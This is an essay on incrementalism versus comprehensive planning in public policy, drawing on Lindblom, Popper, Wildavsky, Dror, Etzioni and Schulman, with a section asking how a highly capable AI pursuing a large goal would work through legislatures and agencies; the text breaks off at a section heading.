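# Incrementalism and comprehensive planning in public policy, and what they imply for an AI with large goals

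## Two methods of making complicated policy decisions

Incrementalism is the view that policymakers usually do, and should, make public policy through repeated small steps, correcting it as they go. The opposing ideal is comprehensive planning, in which policymakers first settle their goals, then examine all the important alternatives and their consequences, and then choose the best. Students of government have argued over the two since the 1950s, and many of them start from Charles Lindblom's ten-page article *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959). Bendor reported in *Incrementalism* (2015) that it was the most cited article in the history of its journal, *Public Administration Review*, with 8,431 citations by March 2014. The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because it concerns how much good analysis helps anyone who has to act through legislatures, agencies and firms.

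### An official deals with inflation, twice

Lindblom begins with an official whose job is to make policy on inflation, and imagines two ways of going about it.

In the comprehensive way, the official starts by listing the values that inflation policy touches, in order of importance: full employment, reasonable business profits, the safety of small savings, the avoidance of a stock market crash. To do this properly the official has to find out what members of the society value, and also how much of one value is worth how much of another. Next comes a list of all possible policies. Nothing is out of bounds, so the list runs from strict central control, which would abolish prices and markets, to a free market with no public controls at all. The official compares the whole list with the help of whatever theory is available, here the theory of prices, and takes the policy that yields the most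 value overall. Lindblom wrote no formula, but one makes the demands of the method plain. Each policy *p* gets a score:

score(*p*) = w₁v₁(*p*) + w₂v₂(*p*) + … + wₙvₙ(*p*)

Here v₁(*p*) is how far policy *p* achieves the first value on the list, and w₁ is that value's weight relative to the others. The official needs every weight, every policy, and a forecast of each policy's effect on each value.

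In the other method, the official sets out to keep prices level, perhaps with an eye on employment, and disregards most other values. The official considers a handful of policies, most of them familiar from past disputes. No theory is precise enough to predict what each would do, so the official looks at what happened after similar small steps in the past. The policies mix the goals in different proportions, so one may hold prices steadier at some risk to jobs while another is safer for jobs but lets prices drift a little. In choosing between them, the official decides at the same time what to do and how much price stability is worth. The official expects only partial success, and so expects to repeat the process as conditions change. In terms of the formula, any value on which two policies score alike drops out of the comparison, and the weights matter only for the small differences between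 the policies.

Lindblom called this successive limited comparisons, or the "branch" method, because it builds outward from the present situation. He called comprehensive planning the "root" method, which starts from fundamentals every time. It is also called "rational-comprehensive", Lindblom's own term, and "synoptic". "Planning" in this sense need not mean a planned economy. The political scientist Edward Banfield noted in *Ends and Means in Planning* (1959) that people used the word for socialism, city layout, regional development and scientific management in industry. He suggested that these might share a method of decision, the choice of means to given ends.

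### Five contrasts

Lindblom compared the two methods on five points. The table below is a shortened version of his, which is reprinted on *Muddling Through*, a University of Utah teaching page.

| | Comprehensive planning (root) | Successive limited comparisons (branch) |
|---|---|---|
| Values and goals | Officials clarify them before they analyse policies | Officials choose goals and policies together |
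| Means and ends | Ends first, then the means to reach them | The two are hard to separate, so means-end analysis often fits badly |
| Test of a good policy | It is the best means to the chosen ends | The people concerned agree on it, whatever their ends |
| Completeness of analysis | It takes in every important factor | It leaves out important outcomes, options and values |
| Reliance on theory | Often heavy | Slight, because past steps serve as the guide |

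Settling values first is difficult partly because officials have nobody to get them from. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom (1961) examined this problem for the United States budget. A voter who backs the winning candidate may dislike that candidate's foreign policy, so officials cannot infer from the election result which foreign policy voters want. Most budget choices never come up in a campaign. People also disagree about what counts as a goal. One politician may see a tax cut as an end in itself, while another sees it as one of several means to full employment. Both can vote for the same tax cut, but if they must first agree on whether it is an end or a means, they may never reach a vote.

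Lindblom therefore tests a policy by whether people agree on it, even if they disagree about its goals. In the 1950s Congress kept agreeing to extend old-age insurance. Lindblom repeated a suggestion that liberals agreed because they wanted stronger federal welfare programmes, and conservatives because they wanted to weaken union demands for private pensions. A planner with a ranked list of goals could not have said which side the policy was a success for, yet both sides thought it was a good one. One weakness of this test is that officials sometimes agree out of shared prejudice, or because they have all missed the same issue, as Lindblom himself observed two years later.

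Lindblom illustrated the problem of completeness with the soil bank, a federal scheme that paid farmers to leave land unplanted. To analyse it fully, he argued, an official would have to trace its effect on farm incomes, then on migration to the cities, family ties, the later need for social security, and taxes. A separate chain of effects runs through crop prices abroad to relations with the Soviet Union. No one can follow all of this, so every analyst leaves things out. An official who compares only policies close to the present one knows roughly what is missing and why, whereas one who attempts comprehensive planning omits things by accident.

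With an adequate theory, an official could predict the effects of a new policy without a long record of small steps. Lindblom thought nobody had such a theory for juvenile delinquency, which would have to cover schools, housing, recreation, jobs, race relations and policing all at once. An official choosing between two procedures for juvenile courts can manage without one by looking at the results of earlier procedural changes. Economic theory was stronger, but it didn't help much with the decisions administrators faced. Economists could predict that an economy without money or prices would misallocate resources, which no administrator was proposing, but not how a given restriction on business mergers would work out, which administrators did have to decide. Lindblom allowed that theory was more adequate in monetary policy than elsewhere, so inflation is a more favorable example for comprehensive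 planning than most policy problems would be.

### Bounded rationality and the confidence of the 1950s

Several of these contrasts rest on bounded rationality, an idea that Lindblom shared with the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. Economists had mostly described a decision maker who knows all the options and can work out which is best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon proposed in a 1955 paper to replace this figure with one whose choices fit the information and computing power that real creatures have. His dictionary entry, *Rationality, bounded* (2008), defines the term as rational choice by someone with limited knowledge and computational capacity. A person with bounded rationality still has reasons and compares options, but often stops at an option that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing.

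After the Second World War, many able people were confident that these limits were being overcome. During the war, scientists, mathematicians and statisticians had worked on military management and logistics, and called the work operations research. Simon (1978) describes in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, how economists then set up a sister field, management science, and how mathematical tools such as linear programming, which finds the best allocation of resources under fixed constraints, came into use for practical decisions. Systems analysis applied the same approach to choosing whole programmes. These methods were attractive because they had clear objectives and explicit calculations, and because they worked on problems of the right size.

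Lindblom objected that operations research worked poorly on large problems. He quoted Charles Hitch, who ran the economics division at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of this work for the US military. Hitch thought that an operations researcher's model could capture most of what matters for traffic on the George Washington Bridge but almost nothing of what matters in a major foreign-policy decision, and that the difficulty grew about tenfold with each level of decision above the lowest. Simon described a similar limit. A model has to run on real data with the computers available, so its builder must either simplify the world until the best answer is computable, or keep more of the real world in the model and accept a good-enough answer. The first approach yields an optimum for the simplified world. Simon still presented these as the two directions such work had taken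 in 1978, after computers had improved for twenty years.

Lindblom's 1961 paper applies the point to government. Economists of the time commonly complained that Congress never looked at the federal budget as a whole, that nobody weighed each cost against each benefit, and that different committees handled taxes and spending. Lindblom replied that the critics had not shown any harm. They had only listed the ways Congress differed from a rational person solving a small problem. But the budget was 2,000 pages long and came to about $70 billion, and committee hearings filled thousands more pages. He thought some problems were so far beyond human powers that flipping a coin was more rational than attempting a reasoned solution.

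He accepted that dividing the work helps, but somebody still has to put the parts together, and the right way to divide it keeps changing. Subordinates sometimes mislead their superiors on purpose, and a subcommittee soon acquires goals of its own. Only some of these problems are failures of calculation, so a faster calculator would get through the 2,000 pages but still receive the misleading reports.

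### Three claims and three kinds of incrementalism

Lindblom made at least three claims, which are easy to mistake for one: that governments move by small steps, that they have to, and that they should.

Lindblom observed that "policy does not move in leaps and bounds," and drew his evidence from the United States. Both parties favoured full employment and unemployment compensation, but differed over definitions and amounts. Between the early 1930s and the Employment Act of 1946, each had gradually accepted that government should support the unemployed. Those small steps still added up to a substantial change within sixteen years. Other countries may also behave differently. *Assessing incrementalism*, a later review of the theory, lists the use of the United States as the model among incrementalism's five basic assumptions.

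Lindblom also made the much stronger claim that administrators cannot do otherwise. He wrote that the root method does not work for complex questions and that administrators are "forced" to use the other. He gave two separate reasons, bounded rationality and politics. On politics, he said that officials keep to small changes in order to be relevant, because the parties and the voters would reject anything larger. This political limit would remain even for an official with unlimited powers of analysis.

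Lindblom's advice against attempting comprehensive planning rests on his view that small steps are easier to predict and correct. Bendor separates this advice from Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning and finds that the criticism has held up better. The evidence for its main premises, that people have cognitive limits and conflicting preferences, has grown stronger since 1959. The advice has a mixed record. Hardly anyone now follows Lindblom's strategy as a whole, but its parts (searching near the present position, adapting repeatedly, pooling many minds) are widely used in computer science and operations research, often alongside the optimising he distrusted. One can therefore accept that no ministry can plan comprehensively and still doubt that staying close to present policy is the best alternative.

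In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), a sequel to his earlier paper, Lindblom acknowledged that he had caused confusion by using the same vocabulary for three different things. The first is incremental analysis, in which the analyst studies only a few options, all close to present policy. In his fuller version, disjointed incrementalism, analysts also consider goals and means together, attend more to present ills than to distant ideals, learn by trial and error, and divide the work among many parties. The second is incremental politics, which is political change by small steps, whatever analysis lies behind it. The third is partisan mutual adjustment, in which parties with different interests bargain with, persuade and react to one another, producing coordination without a central coordinator. Lindblom's example was the distribution of income in the United States. No part of the government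 was in charge of it, and policy resulted from farm groups, unions, school boards, tax authorities and housing agencies each pursuing their own concerns.

Lindblom had some reason to treat small policy changes, limited analysis and bargaining among many groups as one method, because they suit each other. When every change is small, each group can more easily predict what the others will do next and repair any damage. But each can also occur without the others. A ministry may carefully study many radical schemes and then get one minor amendment through parliament. A cabinet may nationalise an industry after comparing two options over a weekend. A dictator who bargains with nobody can still proceed by small steps, and a crisis can lead many quarrelling parties to agree on a large change within a month.

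### The question about AI

Suppose now that the official is an AI that can model, forecast and compare options much better than the best human teams. Suppose too that it has a large goal, such as rebuilding a country's energy supply, which it can reach only if a legislature passes laws, agencies issue permits and firms invest.

Some of the obstacles that Lindblom described come from the limits of human cognition, and this official would not have them. It could keep all 2,000 pages of a budget in mind at once. Other obstacles would remain however capable the official was, such as a subordinate with a reason to mislead it or two politicians who will never agree on what a tax cut is for. Some obstacles are harder to classify. Lindblom warned against big jumps that need predictions "beyond his or anyone else's knowledge", and it is unclear whether this official could make those predictions or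 whether the knowledge exists only after somebody has tried the policy.

Would such an agent plan everything in advance, or would it work step by step, adjusting as it went, like everyone else? How much more would its intelligence let it achieve than a competent ministry already does?

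## The case for small steps

An incrementalist would advise this official to take small steps. Lindblom and his allies gave at least five reasons, which need to be judged separately because one might not apply to a very capable official while another still does.

### Nobody can finish the analysis

A housing law with 20 provisions, each of which a legislature can include or leave out, has 2²⁰ possible versions, a little over a million. An analyst who studied each version for one minute would need about two years without a break, and with 30 provisions about two thousand years. If the analyst considers only adding or removing a single provision from the present law, there are 20 versions to study. But the analyst then risks stopping at a local optimum and missing a much better law that differs in ten provisions.

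Real policies are harder to list than this because money, time and size can take any value. The political scientist Wildavsky (1973), in *If Planning is Everything, Maybe it's Nothing*, pointed out that the number of alternatives could easily be infinite. A planner has to pick a few to study, presumably the most promising, which means guessing the results of the analysis before doing it.

Lindblom thought individuals face the same difficulty as governments. People decide whether to marry, what work to do and how many children to have after briefly considering a few factors. Lindblom hadn't attempted a full survey himself, and he saw no evidence that people would always decide better by attempting one. He also suspected that more ambitious surveys could make government decisions worse by overtaxing people who were already at their limit.

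Charles Hitch's rule for operations research was that problems get ten times harder, and its methods ten times less competent, with each higher level of decision-making. Taken literally, this means that a method that copes well with bridge traffic would be a thousand times less competent three levels up. Hitch was generalising from experience rather than measurement, so the factor of ten is a figure of speech. But he was describing the limits of his own profession, and he had seen a lot of its work.

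An official with limited capacity needs some shortcut, but it doesn't have to be small steps. The economist E. A. G. Robinson drew a different one from Britain's wartime planning, which was to plan in terms of the scarcest resource and let the other decisions follow from that. A government could use this rule to make a change as large as converting a whole economy to war production. Lindblom mentioned Robinson's rule as a possible alternative to his own method. The case for small steps therefore has to rest on the other reasons.

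### People can agree on a policy without ranking their values

Lindblom argued that officials work out what they value as shoppers do, by comparing the particular things on offer. Economists describe a shopper's tastes with curves that show how many apples would make up for the loss of an orange, but no shopper works these out before going to the shop. A person buying a car may not realize that appearance matters until they look at cars. Officials also change their minds about what they value after living with the results of a policy.

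This helps a group as well as a single official. People with opposed ideologies may want the same thing at the margin, and practical constraints sometimes bring them closer. Above all, they can support the same policy for different reasons, as with old-age insurance. Lindblom gives the example of the budget for inspecting income tax returns, where extra spending was supposed to bring in more than it cost. Some legislators want the revenue, some would welcome a weaker income tax, and others like the tax but dislike officials prying into private affairs. They will usually settle on a budget, but nobody can say whether the legislature raised its revenue efficiently, because its members never agreed on which effects counted as drawbacks.

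The philosopher Karl Popper had already argued, in a 1940 lecture called *Ideal and reality in society*, that people can agree on some kinds of policy more easily than others. The software blogger leontrolski (2022) reprints the lecture in *Karl Popper on rewrites* as a warning to programmers who want to scrap everything and start again. Popper's "Utopian" engineer draws up a blueprint of the ideal society and then looks for a way to reach it, while the "piecemeal" engineer looks for the most urgent evils and fights those. Popper thought that people could agree fairly easily that something was an evil, since those who suffer can say so and nobody else would want to change places with them. He thought that very few people, if any, could judge whether a blueprint for a whole society would work.

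The contrast is less sharp than he made it. People who agree that slums are bad can disagree bitterly over rent control, but they are arguing about the same problem and can go and look at it.

### Past steps are the best guide to the next one

Lindblom's 1959 article explains why the shortcut should be a small step, in a passage that a blog reposted as *Relevance as Well as Realism* (2012). Officials have no record to consult when a proposal is unlike anything tried before, and Lindblom thought the consequences of such proposals were typically unpredictable.

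Some simple algebra makes the mechanism clearer, though Lindblom used none. Let *x* be the present level of unemployment benefit, and *f*(*x*) the average time that people stay out of work. Earlier small changes have shown roughly how fast *f* rises with *x*. If the government now raises the benefit by an amount *d*, the forecast is

*f*(*x* + *d*) ≈ *f*(*x*) + *f*′(*x*)·*d*, with an error of about ½*f*″(*x*)·*d*²

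The forecasting error grows with the square of the step, so a 20 per cent rise in the benefit has about a hundred times the error of a 2 per cent rise. Ten rises of 2 per cent, with a measurement after each, would accumulate about a tenth of the error of the single large rise, even if all ten errors went in the same direction. This assumes that effects change smoothly. If claimants behave differently once the benefit passes some threshold, even a long record of small rises below it will not help predict that change.

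Popper answered the objection that engineers design entire factories in advance. They can do so, he argued, because they or earlier engineers have already made all kinds of mistakes. A manufacturer builds a model of a new engine and adjusts it many times before drawing up the final plans. In Popper's view, large-scale planning works only after piecemeal work has supplied the detailed experience, and only within the range of that experience. This is a considerable concession, because it permits a large plan wherever enough small trials have come first, without specifying how many are enough.

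Popper also considered the objection that some things can be learned only from large experiments. A government that tried socialism in one village, for instance, would learn little about how it would work in a whole country. Popper agreed that the village would be an artificial setting, but he pointed out that governments constantly experiment within normal society when they introduce a new tax, a new kind of insurance or a penal reform. Although they can't learn from these experiments how a society would work if most of its institutions changed together, Popper argued that nobody should attempt such a change without the experience to support it.

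Popper had a more general argument against long-range prediction, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1944) and *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). New knowledge changes what societies do, and nobody can predict future knowledge without already having it, so nobody can predict the general course of history. If the argument is sound, it counts against a plan that has to stay right for fifty years, but it has little force against a forecast of the effects of a higher bus fare by next spring.

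### Mistakes show early and do less damage

In a long plan, each action relies on the results of the one before, so, as Wildavsky observed, every error of prediction grows as the plan proceeds. If a plan has ten stages and planners have an independent 90 per cent chance of forecasting each correctly, the probability that all ten forecasts are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With twenty stages it is about 12 per cent. An official who checks the results after each stage has the same 10 per cent chance of error at each one, but can correct the error before building on it.

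Examining a policy's results helps only if officials can tell what went wrong. Popper therefore recommended changing one institution at a time. If sickness rises after a government changes its health insurance, officials would first suspect the insurance, but the cause is much harder to identify if the government has also replaced the courts, the schools and the currency. A mistake in one institution also does limited damage and is fairly easy to fix.

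Popper believed that people in charge of a large reconstruction also become worse at noticing their mistakes. The work inconveniences many people for years, so the leaders learn to ignore complaints, including reasonable ones. Even a benevolent dictator has trouble finding out that a measure has failed, because people are afraid to say so. Powerful interests come to depend on the project, and everyone who has made sacrifices for it wants to believe in it. The aim may also change, because a reconstruction takes longer than one leader's career and the successors may want a different society. Some of the steps already taken would then lead the wrong way.

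Governments that set very large targets have still ended up correcting them by experience. Fidel Castro publicly took the blame for a Cuban sugar quota so high that, according to Wildavsky, workers kept cutting cane long after it had stopped making economic sense. Soviet planners raised an industry's target when the industry met it. When an industry fell short, they put more pressure on it, and if that didn't work they negotiated the target down. Wildavsky saw nothing scientific in setting an arbitrary goal and then changing it in light of the results.

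Some small steps are hard to reverse, and demolishing even one old street is permanent. Some errors are also slow to appear. For example, a minor change to pension rules may look harmless for thirty years. The argument for small steps is strongest for policies such as fees, benefit rates and inspection schedules, where results come quickly and the government can easily restore the old rule.

### Many parties notice more than one analyst does

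Officials who study only a few consequences of each policy will miss important ones. Lindblom argued that somebody else will usually notice them. In his most fully worked-out example, a president and a few advisers agree on a much larger programme of road building to strengthen defence, develop the economy and relieve congestion. They don't consider the states' shares of federal money, the profits of toll roads, deaths in accidents, the homes in the way, or churchgoing.

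When the road plan reaches Congress, representatives of the states and the toll-road authorities speak up and win changes. Other groups wait until an agency starts to carry it out. Years later, church leaders notice that too many people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to bring them back to church. They can do this without ever connecting the problem with the road programme. Each group deals with the harm it can see, so nobody has to collect all the facts in one place.

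These groups adjust to one another in several ways. A group may act and leave the others to cope, or avoid a policy because it would hurt someone who could retaliate. It may also persuade, bargain, form alliances or make threats. Two federal agencies, the Army Engineers and the Reclamation Bureau, produced a joint plan for the Missouri River by exchanging promises. In the 1959 article, Lindblom called such groups the "watchdogs" of their interests, and *Relevance as Well as Realism* describes them as both preventing damage and repairing it afterwards.

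Repair can come too late. Lindblom admitted that one agency might destroy something of value before another could act to protect it, and replied that any form of organisation runs this risk. That is true, but the risk is greater under some forms than others. A planner who had listed the homes in the path of the road might have moved the road. The people in those homes could not wait ten years, as the churchmen could.

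### Does bargaining favour the powerful?

The toll-road authorities in this example have lawyers and a place in the negotiations, while the families on the route may have neither. Policy made by bargaining will presumably favour whoever bargains best, and critics of mutual adjustment object that the best bargainers are mostly people who already have money, organisation or office.

Lindblom conceded part of this from the start. In 1959 he claimed that almost every interest in the United States had a watchdog, but he did not claim that every watchdog was strong enough. Two years later he accepted that accidents of position affect how much an interest counts. He also acknowledged that a group can demand concessions in return for its continued consent to democratic government, and that this sometimes turns into blackmail, as perhaps it had in the fight against desegregation.

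He replied that central planners have no fair set of weights either. Society has no agreed formula for trading one group's interests against another's, so the planner's weights are also somewhat arbitrary, and bargaining needs only to do better some of the time. He also hypothesized that bargaining tends to give more weight to values that many people share or that some people hold intensely. This could be true even if few citizens take part, provided those few want roughly what the others want.

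He offered no evidence for that condition, and it is least likely to hold for people too poor or scattered to organise, where the objection is most serious. The point about planners is stronger, but a planner who writes down the weights gives critics something specific to challenge, whereas nobody chose the weights that result from a bargain.

Lindblom conceded more in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*. He now thought that mutual adjustment worked imperfectly on ordinary policy, and weakly or not at all on the largest questions, such as the distribution of wealth and the privileges of corporations. He still denied that this was an argument for central planning, because in a very unequal society the powerful will influence the planners too.

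### What Lindblom still defended in 1979

In the same article, Lindblom also described strategic analysis, a broader category than simple incremental analysis or disjointed incrementalism. It covers any deliberately chosen set of shortcuts for simplifying a complex problem.

In public housing, for example, a city official doing simple incremental analysis might compare a slightly higher rent with a slightly larger repair budget. Under disjointed incrementalism, the official would start from a complaint, such as broken lifts, try a new maintenance contract in a few buildings, and rely on tenants, builders and the finance department to raise whatever the trial had overlooked. Under strategic analysis, the official could study a large change, such as replacing all public housing with cash payments, after deciding to look only at cost and homelessness. The analysis would still be incomplete,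 but the official would know what it left out.

Lindblom's central claim in 1979 was that no person, committee or research team can complete the analysis of a complex problem, even with "all the resources of modern electronic computation". Such a problem involves too many interacting values, too many alternatives, and too many consequences that extend into an uncertain future. He had argued in 1959 that the real choice was whether to leave things out deliberately or by accident.

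This is probably the most defensible version of his position, and it is much more modest than the original. It implies that analysts should choose what to leave out, but governments need not stay close to the status quo. It also leaves open how good an incomplete analysis can be. A team that traces a thousand consequences of a housing policy and a team that traces ten have both left some out, but the first team's advice may be far better.

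An earlier book, *A Strategy of Decision* (1963), had already limited the advice in another way. In it, Lindblom and the philosopher David Braybrooke sorted decisions by the size of the change and by how well the decision-makers understood it. They thought comprehensive analysis suitable for small, well-understood changes, as in some technical and administrative work. They recommended disjointed incrementalism for small changes that were poorly understood, which they took to be the usual case in politics. They had no worked-out method for wars, revolutions and other great changes that nobody understands well. So under their scheme, an official who came to understand a problem much better should sometimes switch to a different method.

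### Wildavsky's attack on national planning

Lindblom had argued for small steps mainly because planning is difficult. Wildavsky looked at what happened when governments tried to plan, and concluded that planning had failed everywhere.

Wildavsky's argument depends on a strict definition of planning as control of the future by present acts. A government has planned only to the extent that it gets the results it intended. If trying were enough, everyone who acts with a purpose would be planning, and the word would mean nothing. Planning in this sense requires both knowledge of causes and power. An agricultural plan needs the right crops and markets, prices that make farmers willing to plant, and money for seed and fertiliser at the right time. It also has to fit the plans for energy, transport and industry, and Wildavsky thought that knowledge of how policies affect one another was even scarcer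 than knowledge of each alone. The government must also stay in office and remain committed long enough to finish.

Planners commonly answer that a good plan adapts as circumstances change. Wildavsky agreed that adapting was sensible, but he could see no difference between muddling through and adaptive planning in which both the goals and the means keep changing.

Wildavsky tested the idea on two rich countries with good reputations for planning. France seemed the easiest case, since its plans covered only the major sectors and firms followed them voluntarily. But its economy fell short of the targets in the first four plans, and governments ignored or opposed the plan whenever they had more immediate needs. Japan's economy exceeded its targets. Wildavsky took the figures below from an account by Isamu Miyazaki.

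| Japanese plan (fiscal years) | Planned growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–60 | 5% | about 10% |
| 1958–62 | 6.5% | about 10% |
| 1961–70 | 7–8% | 11% (1961–63) |
| 1967–71 | 8.2% | nearly 13% (1967–70) |

In the first year of the 1961–70 plan, business investment reached the level expected for the last year. Wildavsky argued that although the growth was welcome, a plan that wrong couldn't have been guiding anybody.

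The figures show that Japan's planners couldn't forecast their own economy, but not that planning did no good. Wildavsky himself asked what the plans had changed, and a missed target isn't enough to tell, since nobody knows how Japan would have grown without them. His definition also makes success very hard to achieve, because a plan that stays fixed and misses has failed, and one that changes course no longer counts as planning. He saw part of the difficulty. In his example, one country aims for 10 per cent growth and gets 6, while another aims for 4 and gets 3. Most people would rather live in the first country, even though the second came closer to its target.

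The drawbacks of planning that Wildavsky lists don't depend on this test. Ministries put off decisions until the plan is ready. In poor countries, where trained people are scarce, planning takes up the time of both the planners and the officials who must answer their questions. Planners also prefer big projects, because these justify expensive studies and make reputations, while country schools and feeder roads do neither. A planning office may therefore push a government towards large steps even where many small ones would do more good.

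## The case for comprehensive plans and large steps

Few of Lindblom's critics defended comprehensive planning in the form he had attacked. Atkinson (2011), in *Lindblom's lament*, suggests that this form may have been something of a straw man, taken seriously only by some academic economists. He adds, however, that decision theory before Lindblom and Simon relied heavily on such ideals. The textbook chapter *Policy Adoption* notes that even a comprehensive planner may ignore absurd and far-fetched options. The critics argued that small steps fail under particular conditions, and that officials then need wider analysis, a larger change, or both. A very capable analyst could do the wider analysis alone, but would usually need other people's help to make the larger change.

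### When present policy is bad or the problem is new

The policy scholar Yehezkel Dror replied to Lindblom in the same journal in 1964, asking whether muddling through was science or inertia. He thought the method was sound only where the results of present policy were broadly satisfactory and both the problem and the means of dealing with it stayed much the same over time.

Lindblom's method depends on all three. Starting from present policy saves effort only if a good answer lies near it, and past steps are a guide only while the problem and the tools stay the same. Before antibiotics, for example, a health ministry could compare slightly longer and slightly shorter stays in tuberculosis sanatoria. Once drugs could cure the disease, decades of such comparisons were of little use. Dror also feared that officials who disliked change would use Lindblom's article as a respectable excuse for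 avoiding it.

Atkinson finds it hard to imagine an adequate small response to the collapse of a cod fishery, institutionalised discrimination, or the failure of a country's car industry. According to *Policy Adoption*, critics complain that incrementalism offers no guidance on crises such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, or on major changes such as the American tax cut of 2001.

Lindblom answered in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* that the speed of change depends on how often governments take steps as well as how large the steps are. Small changes provoke less opposition, so a government can make more of them. A benefit that rises by 3 per cent a year is about 80 per cent higher after twenty years. If a single rise of 50 per cent takes twenty years to get through a legislature, claimants end up with less and get nothing extra in the meantime. *Policy Adoption* attributes the vast difference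 between today's Social Security programme and the one Congress authorised in 1935 to a great many incremental decisions.

Like Lindblom, and like Andrew Weiss and Edward Woodhouse in their 1992 defence, Atkinson thinks incrementalism is not inherently conservative. He thinks critics have often blamed small steps for the effects of taking none. Lindblom spent his career arguing against those who wanted to work out the best policy afresh whenever conditions changed, and gave much less attention to governments that do nothing. If a legislature leaves the minimum wage unchanged for ten years while prices rise, small annual increases would solve the problem.

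This answers the charge of conservatism where there is time for many steps, but not in the case of the cod. A fish stock that shrinks by 30 per cent a year is down to about a third after three years, while a catch limit that the government trims by 5 per cent a year is still at 86 per cent of its old level. Dror's point about new problems is weaker, because nobody has a record to learn from when a problem is new, and analysts may have nothing better to offer. Vital City's *Incrementalism Beats YOLO* likewise argues that the "bold and broad" programmes people call for today often have no evidence behind them and amount to a leap into the unknown.

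Dror's first condition also leaves open who must find present policy satisfactory. *Assessing incrementalism* concludes that the theory assumed a strong consensus on values, and that globalisation and "culture wars" have made this assumption untenable. If half of a country thinks the present abortion law is a grave wrong and the other half thinks it protects a basic right, they have no common starting point for bargaining over details.

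### A rough survey before a close look

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni objected that small decisions take place within a setting created by larger ones. When the United States entered the Korean War in 1950, its defence spending roughly doubled as a share of national output. Spending changed much less from year to year in the later 1950s, but it stayed near the new level. Most of the budget decisions were small, but the decision to fight did more to determine the total than all the small ones combined. *Policy Adoption* reports that Etzioni, like other critics, also thought incremental decisions favour the powerful.

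Etzioni proposed mixed scanning as his alternative in 1967. In *Mixed Scanning Model of Decision Making in Organizations*, Etzioni (2016) defines it as a hierarchy in which fundamental decisions set the direction, and incremental decisions prepare for them or work out their details. "Scanning" means searching for information, evaluating it and drawing conclusions. The method includes rules for dividing effort between the two levels and for changing that division when the situation changes.

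Etzioni illustrated mixed scanning with a system of weather satellites. A comprehensive planner would photograph the entire sky in detail as often as possible. An incrementalist would photograph the places where storms had formed recently, and perhaps a few nearby, and would miss a storm that formed anywhere else. Mixed scanning uses two cameras. A wide-angle camera first covers the whole sky without much detail, and a second camera then takes detailed pictures of the areas that looked suspicious.

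Some invented numbers show why this can be a bargain. Divide the sky into 10,000 squares, and suppose that a detailed picture of a square costs 100 times as much as a rough one. With a rough picture as the unit of cost:

| Method | What it photographs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive planning | All 10,000 squares in detail | 1,000,000 |
| Small steps | 200 familiar squares in detail | 20,000 |
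| Mixed scanning | All 10,000 roughly, then 100 in detail | 20,000 |

Mixed scanning covers the whole sky and examines 100 squares closely, for the same effort as the incrementalist's survey. Etzioni accepted that it will miss any storm that shows up only in detail. His second objection to photographing everything was that, even if somebody could analyse all the pictures, they might reveal far more clouds than anyone could seed to bring rain or weaken a hurricane. Reducing the effort of analysis would remove the first difficulty but not this limit on action.

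For policy decisions, Etzioni gave more explicit instructions in *The Active Society* (1968). Decision-makers list the options that come to mind and discard any with a crippling objection: the means don't exist, or the option violates their own basic values or those of people whose support they need. They study the remaining options a little more closely, discard some more, and repeat. They then carry out the chosen option in stages, leaving the most expensive and least reversible stages until late where possible.

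*Policy Adoption* cites David Rosenbloom and Robert Kravchuk's suggestion that the American government already does something like this. The Council of Economic Advisers watches the whole economy and alerts the president to particular trouble spots. Agencies also project their budgets five or ten years ahead, which can show where a series of small annual changes is leading. The chapter adds that the more power decision-makers can mobilise to carry out their decisions, the more scanning they can realistically do. For example, a mayor who can't change the tax system gains little from an elaborate survey of tax systems.

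Lindblom came close to this position with his strategic analysis of 1979, and he wanted speculative, even utopian, thinking to supplement the study of small changes. But he did not accept that small steps without a master decision must drift. Atkinson agrees with him on this, as do Weiss and Woodhouse, and they seem right, since a government can keep reducing road deaths for forty years without ever choosing a final design for its roads. Etzioni's main criticism of the 1959 method is still valid, however. An official who never looks beyond familiar ground will miss obvious opportunities and dangers elsewhere, though a brief survey is often enough to prevent this.

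### Policies that achieve nothing below a threshold

People who favour small steps also assume that a small amount of a policy produces a small amount of benefit. Schulman (1975), in *Nonincremental Policy Making*, argued that political scientists had built this assumption into their theories by picturing government as handing out benefits piece by piece, in proportion to power or publicised need. He thought some policies were indivisible. His main example was crewed space exploration, where a government that pays for half of a Moon landing does not get half of the benefit.

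A simple model makes the problem clear. Let *c* be the amount a government commits, *T* the smallest commitment that works, and *B* the benefit of success. Then

net benefit = −*c* if *c* < *T*, and *B* − *c* if *c* ≥ *T*

Suppose that *T* is 100 and *B* is 300. A commitment of 5 loses 5, and a commitment of 50 loses 50, but a commitment of 100 gains 200. An official who starts at zero and compares only nearby budgets will always prefer the smaller one. Zero is therefore a local optimum, and the official will never reach the budget needed to get to the Moon.

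Urban decay may have a different kind of threshold. Schulman cites the economist William Baumol's account of a spiral of decay, in which residents leave a declining district, the city collects less tax there and cuts services, and more residents leave. A small grant may slow the decline for only a year. A large enough programme could in principle reverse it, so that returning residents pay for further improvement.

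An incrementalist can reply that the engineers behind the Moon landing worked in steps. NASA first flew one astronaut at a time in the Mercury programme, then practised meeting and docking in orbit with the two-person Gemini craft. Apollo crews flew round the Moon twice before another crew landed. Engineers used what they learned from each flight in the next. But the political commitment had to be large, because hardly anyone would have paid for Gemini on that scale as an end in itself.

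President Kennedy also committed to the moon landing without a comprehensive analysis. Eight days after Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961, he asked for advice on what the United States could do in space, and five weeks later he proposed the landing to Congress. His advisers had compared a handful of options. The example therefore supports large steps much better than it supports comprehensive planning.

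Promoters of a failing project can also use the idea of a threshold to seek more money. They can always claim that the project needs just a little more to succeed, and without a reliable estimate of *T* nobody can refute them. If the threshold in the model were really 400, a government that committed 300 would lose all of it, and even success would cost more than it was worth. Large commitments can also be hard to sustain. Schulman's sources include a report of space scientists resigning from NASA in August 1969, a month after the first Moon landing.

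Schulman's objection still holds despite these replies. Some worthwhile policies do have thresholds, and officials cannot find them by comparing policies that differ only slightly. They need analysis to provide other evidence that a threshold exists and roughly where it lies.

### Trials that teach nothing

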